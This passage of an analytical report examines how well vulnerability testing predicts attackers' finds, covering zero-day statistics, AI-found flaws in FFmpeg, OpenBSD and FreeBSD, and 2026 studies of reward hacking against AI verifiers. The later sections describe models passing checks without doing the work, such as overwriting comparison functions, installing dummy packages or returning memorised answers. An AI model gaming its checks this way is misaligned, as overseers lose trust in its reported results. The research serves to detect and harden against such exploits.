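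One of the 17 was in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Developers had fixed it in 2013 and accidentally undone the fix in 2016. Another, in Firefox, was a variant of a crash that fuzzing had found before the attack. Developers fixed the crash in 2021 but left the related flaw open. Eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

Google blames many variants on incomplete patches. A bug report usually includes an example input that triggers the flaw, and the software company often blocks only that way of triggering it and leaves the underlying mistake unfixed. Stone (2022) judged that better patches and regression tests, which check that old bugs have not returned, could have prevented at least half of the 18 zero-days known by the middle of that year.

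The share of variants may overstate how predictable attackers are. Defenders who know about a flaw look for similar ones, so they are more likely to catch an attack that uses a variant than one that uses an unrelated flaw. Google lists better detection among the possible reasons for the rise since 2020. Nobody knows how many of the undetected zero-days were variants. Attackers do not always need an old flaw to start from. In 2023, for example, they found the WebP flaw in code that had been fuzzed for years.

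Testers and attackers sometimes find the same flaw. In July 2022 Man Yue Mo, a researcher at GitHub, told Android's security team about a vulnerability in the driver for a common graphics chip. The team declined to fix it, saying it affected only certain devices, and referred it to ARM, which makes the driver. ARM released a fix in October. In November, four months after the report, Google discovered attackers using the flaw. Android did not include the fix until April 2023, so its users were exposed despite the report. The attackers may have found the flaw independently or learned about it from ARM's fix.

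Google believes it is becoming more common for two attackers, or an attacker and a researcher, to find the same vulnerability, but says it can't measure the rate. It suggests this happens partly because people read the same published research and get similar ideas. If so, some of these discoveries are less independent than they look.

Attackers also pass exploits to one another. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, describes groups linked to China that appear to share exploits, and surveillance companies that sell them to many customers. Two attackers with the same exploit may therefore have got it from one discoverer. Counting them as a collision would then exaggerate how similar attackers' searches are.

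### Attackers who move elsewhere

The same review shows how quickly attackers' targets can change. Defenders recorded 90 zero-days in use in 2025, and fewer than 10 percent were in browsers, down from 37 percent (15 of 41) in 2022. Nearly half were in products for businesses, especially security and networking equipment such as firewalls, which often can't run software that detects intruders.

Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding. To the extent that browsers did become harder to attack, testing and hardening them worked, and one result was that attackers moved to other products. A tester who had studied the browser attacks of 2021 would have been preparing for the wrong products.

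Whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers also depends on the kind of flaw. Memory errors made up only about 35 percent of the zero-days in 2025. Many of the others let attackers inject commands or bypass a login check, and memory-error detectors don't catch those flaws. Many of the flaws in security and networking equipment came from missing checks on input or user permissions, which a competent penetration tester might well have found.

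### Few recorded vulnerabilities are ever used

The security firm VulnCheck counted over 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025, and says researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

Attacks have grown much more slowly than vulnerability disclosures. Garrity (2026), in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, identified 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known in the first half of the year. That was 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities fell to 1.4 percent, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023.

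Other counts give a similar picture, though the size of the gap varies. Published vulnerabilities rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited ones rose 37 percent, according to the networking company Cisco (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had already used. Google's count shows faster growth in attacks, with 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). At that pace, the yearly total would rise by about two-thirds.

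The 1.4 percent figure is not the probability that attackers will eventually use a given vulnerability, because many of the 495 were published before 2026 and attackers will start using some of this year's vulnerabilities later. Garrity found a median delay of 80 days between publication and the first known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025.

The ratio can also be low when testers are looking in the right places. An attacker who already has a way in doesn't need a hundred more, so the ratio would fall as testers found more flaws, even if attackers could find all of them too. Some flaws are also fixed before any attacker uses them, which lowers the ratio even though the testers have succeeded.

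When attackers use a recorded flaw, they may have learned of it from the tester's published report. An attack that starts from such a report is poor evidence that the tester predicted what attackers would find by themselves. In about 23 percent of Garrity's cases, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, so those attackers had probably not learned of the flaw from the public record. In the rest, the evidence came later, and many of the attackers may have read the announcement or compared the program before and after the fix. Google's analysts think that attackers may find it easier to use AI for this kind of comparison than to discover new zero-days.

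VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had discovered with the help of AI, which is close to the ratio for all vulnerabilities. With only 14 cases, the true share could easily be half that or one and a half times as high, and many of these flaws had been public for only a short time. The result does not suggest that AI-assisted searchers are better than others at finding the flaws attackers want, but only a large difference would show up in so few cases.

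### How much a fix takes away from an attacker

The low overlap in RAND's data weakens the claim that fixing a tester's findings leaves attackers with nothing to use. Suppose an attacker holds ten exploits for the same program, each based on an unrelated flaw, and testers find each flaw at the rate implied by an average life of 6.9 years. After five years, the testers will have found about half of the flaws, but the chance that they will have found all ten is about 1 in 750. An attacker who needs only one working exploit will almost certainly still have one.

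Now suppose that the ten flaws are variants of a single mistake, and that developers who learn of one search for the rest and fix them all. The testers then need to find only one. If the chances of finding each flaw are still independent, the testers have a 77 percent chance of finding at least one within the first year, and the attacker would then lose the use of all ten.

Neither case is realistic, but together they show why variants matter so much. If attackers often reuse known patterns, as they did in 2022, a tester who finds one flaw can help remove several others that no tester has found. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that others tend to rush to search a piece of code as soon as someone publishes a flaw in it. This should help remove related flaws, at least when some of those searching report what they find.

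Fixing one flaw can also disable an exploit that relies on several. In late 2025 Google obtained an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access device that combined a new flaw with two that SonicWall had already patched. If an exploit needs three flaws and testers have an independent 10 percent chance of finding each, they have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one, and fixing it would break the exploit. The attacker may be able to substitute another flaw, which Ablon and Bogart note can be trivial or difficult.

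Most of the benefit of finding related flaws depends on how developers respond to a tester's report. If they block only the input the tester supplied, an attacker with nine variants of the same mistake can keep using them all, and the published fix may show other attackers where to look.

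## What stronger AI searchers found in code already tested

In 2026 AI models searched a lot of code that fuzzers and experts had been examining for years. Most of the flaws they found had been there all along, so the results are close to a natural experiment on how well a good testing record predicts what a better searcher will find. The best-documented searcher is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available.

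### How Mythos Preview searched

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with an input to demonstrate it.

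The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. Another copy read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

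The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. They had reported 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to Mozilla, and all of them turned out to be real.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to decode audio and video, cost about $10,000.

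### The FFmpeg bug

The H.264 video format divides each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups these into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs the pixels of the macroblock next to it, but it may use them only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of slice numbers, roughly like this:

```
fill the table with 65535            (meaning "no slice here")
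for each slice, numbered 0, 1, 2, ...
    for each macroblock in the slice:
        table[macroblock] = slice number
        if table[left neighbour] == slice number:
            treat the neighbour as part of this slice
```

Each 16-bit entry in the table can hold numbers up to 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mark positions that belong to no slice. The slice counter has 32 bits and no enforced upper limit. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets close to 65,535.

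An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered 0 to 65,535. When FFmpeg reaches a macroblock of the last slice at the left edge of the picture, it looks up the slice number of the neighbour to the left. No such neighbour exists, but the table of slice numbers has a padding entry there, which still contains 65,535. Because the two numbers match, FFmpeg treats the missing macroblock as real and writes outside its allocated memory.

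The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the vulnerability as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

As with GitHub's division by zero, coverage feedback doesn't help a fuzzer here. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. That may represent only about 20 seconds of high-definition video. A frame has 8,160 macroblocks, so if the line runs about once per macroblock and Anthropic counted every execution, five million is about 600 frames. The count is also little evidence of how many different slice numbers the tools tried.

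### The OpenBSD bug

The OpenBSD bug was 27 years old. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can acknowledge the ranges of bytes that have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start.

An implausible start is usually harmless. But the byte positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap around to zero, and OpenBSD ordered them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. This goes wrong for positions about half the range apart. An attacker could choose a start that seemed to come both before the hole and after the last acknowledged byte, which should be impossible. OpenBSD then deleted the only hole on its list and tried to attach a new hole to the deleted one, which crashed the machine.

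The run that found this bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed.

### What the weaker models would have predicted

Anthropic also compared models by running each one once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Its researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of what the program does next.

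| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The weaker models' results would have predicted the number of crashes to within a factor of about four, but they were much less useful for predicting severity. Opus 4.6 reached tier 5 on none of the 7,000 entry points. By the 3/n rule for clean results, its chance of doing so was at most about 3 in 7,000 per entry point, with 95 percent confidence, so a second pass by Opus 4.6 should have produced at most about three such crashes on average. Mythos Preview produced ten, which is consistent with the rule because the rule applies only to another pass by the same searcher.

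The difference was larger when the models had to write exploits. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla then fixed. When researchers asked it to exploit them in the unpatched version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The target imitated one part of Firefox but lacked the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. These exploits would therefore not have taken over a real user's machine.

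Both models tried to exploit the same Firefox flaws, which the weaker model, Opus 4.6, had found. Its findings therefore predicted where the stronger model would succeed, even though its failed exploits predicted almost nothing. A developer who put off fixing those flaws because Opus 4.6 could hardly ever exploit them would have made a serious mistake. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but it stopped being true of AI models in general about a month later.

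Two later benchmarks from outside researchers show the same pattern. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which gives a model a known vulnerability and two hours to exploit it, with several defences switched off by default. Out of 898 vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Mythos Preview also broke into another 69 targets through a flaw other than the one it was given, so fixing only the known flaw would not have kept it out of those.

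The other benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 old vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. All the models could trigger them, but only Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in the standard set-up, in 21 of the 41 cases. For one of these vulnerabilities, it used an approach that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed with another expert, who had written an earlier exploit. They had quickly dismissed it as too complex. So human judgement about which attacks are too complex may be another poor guide to what a stronger searcher will do.

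Testing a weak model with expert help might give some warning of what its successor will do without help. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit a FreeBSD vulnerability, but only with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview had exploited it alone. The AI agent on the university network also exploited flaws it had previously missed after it received hints. However, one FreeBSD exploit and four hinted vulnerabilities are limited evidence that this kind of testing can forecast what later models will do.

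### Attention, money and source code

Mythos Preview was more skilled than earlier searchers, but some of the old flaws may also have survived because nobody had looked at the right code. The FreeBSD vulnerability was an ordinary buffer overflow, much like the one in the thermostat parser. A file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with room for 96. The flaw went unnoticed for 17 years and let anyone on the internet take over a server running the service. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such code because they assume somebody has already checked it.

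A person who noticed the overflow might still have dismissed it, because compilers often protect against such overflows by placing a guard value in memory and checking whether it has changed. But FreeBSD's compiler setting added the guard only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and the programmers had declared this array as integers, so the function had no guard. The researchers say they might have dismissed the flaw too if they had only read the code. They learned it was exploitable because the model produced a working exploit.

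Before Mythos Preview, weaker Claude models had also found over 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The 14 were equivalent to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025.

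Separating skill from attention would require giving human experts the same code and the same budget. The OpenBSD search cost about as much as the ten professionals on the university network were paid in total, but no comparable team searched OpenBSD. The distinction matters less to anyone relying on a clean record, because if a $20,000 search is enough to find old flaws in a well-tested system, an attacker can pay for one too.

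Mythos Preview also read the source code, which a fuzzer doesn't do. Reading it was probably essential for finding the FFmpeg slice bug, because the code shows that 65,535 has a special meaning, but it may not have been essential for all the findings. In Anthropic's public ledger of its findings, *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes an overflow in an FFmpeg audio decoder that a "fuzzed input" triggered through an ordinary harness for that decoder. *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* attributes a similar overflow in another audio decoder to fuzzer-generated input. Conventional fuzzing with more time or better inputs might have found both.

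Such a searcher can also find flaws in software whose source code is hidden. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then search it and check suspected flaws against the original programs. They report finding flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but they gave no details because the flaws were still unpatched.

That secrecy makes selective reporting hard to rule out. In April, over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were unpatched, and Anthropic chose which of the rest to describe. For some that it did not describe, it published hashes, short codes that anyone can check against the documents once they are released. A hash proves that Anthropic had a certain file on that date, but not that the file contains anything impressive. The researchers did report some failures. For example, after several thousand scans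 of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that could be triggered over a network but had not managed to exploit any of them that way. Selective reporting is also less of a concern for the comparison on 7,000 entry points than for the individual stories, because the comparison's totals include the entry points where the models found nothing.

### A disappointing scan of curl

A developer outside Anthropic reported a much less impressive result. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the widely used data transfer program curl, describes a scan of curl by someone with access to Mythos Preview. The model searched 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement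 about the model was mainly marketing.

Curl was an unusually hard target, though, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg notes that those tools had easier bugs to find because they came first, and he considers AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

The scan's short list was also a poor guide to how many flaws remained. Later in May, Stenberg wrote that the curl team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, with half the release cycle still to go. The scan had missed as many as eleven of them, unless the developers had already fixed them when it ran. They came from outside reports, which were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, many from researchers using AI.

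### 21 more flaws in FFmpeg

Google's AI system Big Sleep found 13 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, and Mythos Preview then found more. The security startup depthfirst searched the same code afterwards, without access to Mythos Preview. In *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, depthfirst reports that its system found 21 more zero-days for about $1,000, or under $50 each. Several of these flaws were 15 to 20 years old.

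The system first finds where an attacker's data can enter the program, such as the code that reads each file format, and follows that data through the code. When it suspects a flaw, it checks that an attacker controls the right values and that the program can reach the faulty line, then builds an input that triggers the flaw. Anthropic gave each copy of its model a single file, whereas depthfirst directed its models along the path of the attacker's data, which may make flaws that involve several files easier to see.

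Other work also suggests that the method matters. In APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reports replicating the kind of findings Anthropic made, and finding new zero-days, with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, a model anyone can download. The researcher credits the software that coordinates the models.

Both accounts come from people promoting their own tools. Both searches also began after AI models were known to have found old flaws in such code, an advantage Mythos Preview didn't have. The comparison between $1,000 and $10,000 isn't quite fair either, because Anthropic's search had no fixed number of bugs to find and depthfirst's figure probably leaves out the cost of developing its system.

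A more important doubt is whether Mythos Preview had missed the 21 flaws. In April, Anthropic was still reporting many of its FFmpeg findings privately, so anywhere from none to all 21 of depthfirst's discoveries may already have been among them. Even if all 21 were, the result would show that a search with weaker models and a small budget can find old flaws in heavily tested code. That weakens the case that limiting access to the strongest models will keep attackers from finding such flaws. The gap between models was much larger for exploiting flaws than for finding them, although depthfirst did demonstrate a first step towards running an attacker's code through FFmpeg.

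### What maintainers confirmed and fixed

Anthropic's ledger gives a fuller record than the April examples. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the totals for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger shows how far the work had come by 2 November:

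| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from all Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without outside review, so these are not successive stages of one process. Anthropic engaged the six outside firms that reviewed reports.

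The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but this rate can't be applied to all 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the firms had reviewed only about 17 percent of them. Anthropic prioritizes findings that seem severe, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. The rate also counts a bug as real if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it.

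Maintainers had released patches for 629 of the reported flaws, or 12 percent, up from 6 percent in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) understates this progress by counting only 217 fixes, and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 includes every reported flaw with a released patch.

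A low patch rate is also weak evidence that the findings are false, because most of them have been waiting for human review, which Anthropic describes as the step that limits the whole process. For example, the first FFmpeg audio flaw entered Anthropic's tracker on 26 March but didn't reach FFmpeg's developers until 28 May. They released a patch eight days later.

Maintainers have considered the flaws less serious than the reviewers did. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) instead compares Claude's ratings with the maintainers'. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

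Reports without outside review can be much less accurate. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches the code of projects that sign up. According to VulnCheck, curl published 34 reports from the service, of which it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Curl is only one project, and a very demanding one, but these results suggest that the model's weak point is identifying what a project regards as a vulnerability. No tool can show it which risks curl's developers have deliberately left to their users.

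Since October, Anthropic has let vetted security professionals use later models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The dashboard combines the findings of all Anthropic's models, so it can't show how much better the newest ones are. A rise in the total could come from better models, more computing or more projects.

The ledger may contain some evidence about rediscovery. VulnCheck counted two entries marked as duplicates in September and about 1,650 in November, more than a fifth of its 7,349 findings. VulnCheck takes this to mean that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. There are some clear examples. In June, VulnCheck described a flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it, and by September Garrity had counted 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived.

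If most of the duplicates are like this, AI searchers find the same flaws as each other far more often than the public found the flaws in RAND's private collection. Defenders' AI searches would then indicate fairly well what attackers with similar tools will find, even though attackers are so far known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But the number of duplicates rose from two to about 1,650 in eight weeks, which looks partly like a change in how they were recorded, and some may be two copies of Claude reporting the same bug.

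## Experiments that search AI reward checks for exploits

In 2026 several research groups searched for exploits in the verifiers that score AI models. Unlike most security records, their experiments can show what a search missed, because a researcher who has tested a verifier with one model can run a stronger model on it the next day and count the additional exploits it finds.

### Fuzzing a verifier

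Ray (2026) fuzzed three kinds of small verifier in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. One checks answers to arithmetic questions, another checks tool calls (structured requests from a model to other software, for example to schedule a meeting), and the third runs unit tests on short Python functions. The searcher is a script that writes flawed answers of known types. An arithmetic answer might include the right number early on but end with a different one, and a Python function might print the expected result without computing it. The oracle is a stricter version of each verifier. If the ordinary version accepts an answer and the strict one rejects it, the answer is a candidate exploit.

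The ordinary verifiers accepted 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray added the fixes one at a time to see which mattered. Requiring a marker before the final answer cut the share of wrong arithmetic answers accepted from 83 to 23 percent, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero.

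An attacker that saw only the reward and drew from a fixed pool of prepared answers found an arithmetic exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all of them. This is weak evidence about real verifiers because Ray planted the bugs and wrote flawed answers to match them, so much of the pool probably consisted of exploits.

Ray's tests of existing open-source checkers are more informative. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without stating it as the final answer. Another, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzer likewise finds no bugs when its harness never reaches the vulnerable code.

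Even an accurately measured error rate may not predict what a model will learn from a verifier. Suppose one verifier wrongly accepts 1 percent of answers at random, and another accepts every answer that ends with a certain phrase, which 1 percent of answers happen to do. The random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but a model trained with the second verifier can learn to end every answer with the phrase.

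*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this link between a verifier's errors and training. It starts from formal policy rules, for which a program can always compute the correct reward, and damages the verifier in seven ways. It measures each damaged verifier's error before training, then trains a small model against each while the exact verifier also scores every attempt. The model lost some of its true reward in every repetition with one verifier that was too generous, and it exploited a second generous verifier even more. The paper also cites work by Egashira and colleagues, in which systematic errors affected training in ways that the error rate did not predict.

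### Wrong patches that pass the tests

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined real coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task asks a model to fix a reported problem in an open-source project, and the verifier runs the project's tests on the result. Claude Sonnet 4, the searcher, saw the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. For the oracle, Rajan ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs and compared their behavior.

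Sonnet 4 wrote patches that passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks. On three of those, every passing patch was a correct fix, so Rajan counted 11 tasks (22 percent) as hackable. One exploit applied the fix only to the exact file names in the test.

Rajan then gave the same prompt to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times. It broke 28, 29 and 28 tasks, an average of 58 percent, and 35 different tasks in total. Sonnet 4 had broken only 11 tasks, so at least 24 of those 35 were among the 38 on which it had found nothing. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 broke at least 17 of the 38 in its first run. Sonnet 4's failure to break a task was therefore a poor predictor of whether Sonnet 5.5 would also fail with the same prompt.

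Sonnet 5.5's runs overlapped much more. Only six of its 85 finds were tasks that no other run broke, so by the Good-Turing estimate, a find in a fourth run would have about a 7 percent chance of being new. The estimate applies only to another run of the same searcher.

The percentages depend on what counts as an exploit, because a patch can behave differently from the official fix and still be a good solution. If Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the problem report describes, the rates fall to 8 percent for Sonnet 4 and 22 percent for Sonnet 5.5. The models in this experiment were also shown part of the correct fix, which models in training don't normally see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 broke 32 percent of tasks, and 31 percent of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

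Engineers spent 404 hours on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 original tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. It attempted each task twice, once without the tests and once after reading them.

The audit also covers training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model trained on recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 of these attempts whose patches differed from the official fix. About 19 percent of the patches behaved differently on a case in the problem report, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes. Many may be honest mistakes that the tests missed. But one patch detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table, although nobody had asked the model to cheat.

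More sophisticated search methods did not always find more exploits. Rajan gave an AI agent an hour to attack each of 61 scientific tasks, and it earned the reward on none of them. A simple script then corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks, for example by scaling them or replacing numbers with missing values. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The agent had already attacked four of those five and failed each time.

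### Training a model to attack a reward model

Some objectives are harder to inspect because the score comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the Hacker, to search a fixed reward model for exploits. The oracle is a small classifier, the Auditor, that estimates from the reward model's internal activations whether an answer deserves its score.

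The researchers train the Hacker and the Auditor together. The Hacker is rewarded for high scores and penalized when the Auditor flags a likely exploit, while the Auditor trains on the Hacker's recent answers. The Auditor's examples of exploits are answers that score higher than the one people preferred but whose activations differ suspiciously from that answer's. The researchers then train a new model with the same reward model and reduce its reward whenever the Auditor flags a likely exploit.

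With ordinary training, the rate at which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, a form of sycophancy, rose from 34 to 68 percent. With the Auditor, it ended at 36 percent. Cheating on coding tasks rose from 4 to 57 percent with ordinary training and to 18 percent with the Auditor. In a separate check on high-scoring answers, the reward model barely distinguished genuine answers from exploits, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average scores were 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits.

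In one comparison, Beigi and colleagues measured how much it helps to fix only the exploits that a tester has found. They retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits and then trained a new model against it. This removed about three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy but less than half of the increase in cheating on code. The new model had the same starting point as the Hacker, so it did not need to be more skilled than the Hacker to exploit the retrained reward model.

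The Auditor also had trouble with unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or needlessly long answers scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When either the training or the test involved code, the score fell to 0.55 to 0.62.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar limit on models that search for exploits. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 types of coding exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. A model told to look for exploits may therefore behave quite differently from one in ordinary training, and the size of the difference depends on the model.

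### An audit of 1,860 tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a weaker model can harden a verifier against a stronger one. The researchers first audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) tried to pass each task's verifier without doing the work or seeing the verifier's code.

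The models earned the reward in 4,848 attempts. An AI judge classified 3,632 of these (75 percent) as hacks and most of the rest as honest solutions. The hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also reports 3,632 hacks, but in 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent. The two papers may differ in how they treat tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

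Many tasks had more than one exploit. One task asked the model to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed it in three different ways, and blocking any one would have left the other two. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display, or replaced the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones.

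### A weaker model attacks and repairs

Zeng and colleagues first isolated each verifier. In the original tasks, the model and the verifier shared a workspace, so a model could replace the programs the verifier relied on. The researchers moved the verifier to a fresh container and copied in only the files on a list of the task's expected outputs. They built the first version of the list automatically, by running a reference solution and recording which files it changed.

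A loop then attacked and repaired the isolated verifier. For two of the three benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna played both the attacker and the repairer:

```
repeat up to 15 times:
    attacker reads the verifier's code and tries to cheat, up to 3 times
    if all the attempts fail:  normally stop and call the task "robust"
    repairer changes the verifier or the list of copied files
    keep the change only if:
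        an AI reviewer agrees that it preserves the real checks
        all the saved honest solutions still pass
        a fresh model can still solve the task honestly
```

On one task, the model had to correct a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. The isolated verifier at first copied the whole project folder, including its tests, so the attacker supplied easier tests. The repairer limited the copying to one file and added its own tests. The attacker then overwrote the library function that compares results so that it did nothing. The repairer wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. After several more rounds, the verifier checked the answers independently and made sure every test had run.

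Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that could read the final verifier's code, failed to cheat it in three attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version that the researchers had repaired only once, based on exploits collected beforehand. That version still relied on the library's comparison function, a weakness that became obvious only after other exploits had stopped working. A longer list of exploits against the original verifier might therefore not have exposed it.

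### Stronger models attack the repaired verifiers

The researchers tested 102 tasks from Terminal Bench with Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made three attempts per task in each of three conditions. It had no help, or descriptions of eight published exploits, or the current verifier's code. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded, first with the original verifier, then after isolation, and finally after the loop:

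| Attacker | No help | Published exploits | Verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 87.3 → 47.1 → 17.6 | 100 → 27.5 → 6.9 | 100 → 99.0 → 71.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6 → 31.4 → 12.7 | 99.0 → 4.9 → 3.9 | 98.0 → 96.1 → 61.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3 → 28.4 → 12.7 | 46.1 → 5.9 → 1.0 | 95.1 → 87.3 → 58.8 |

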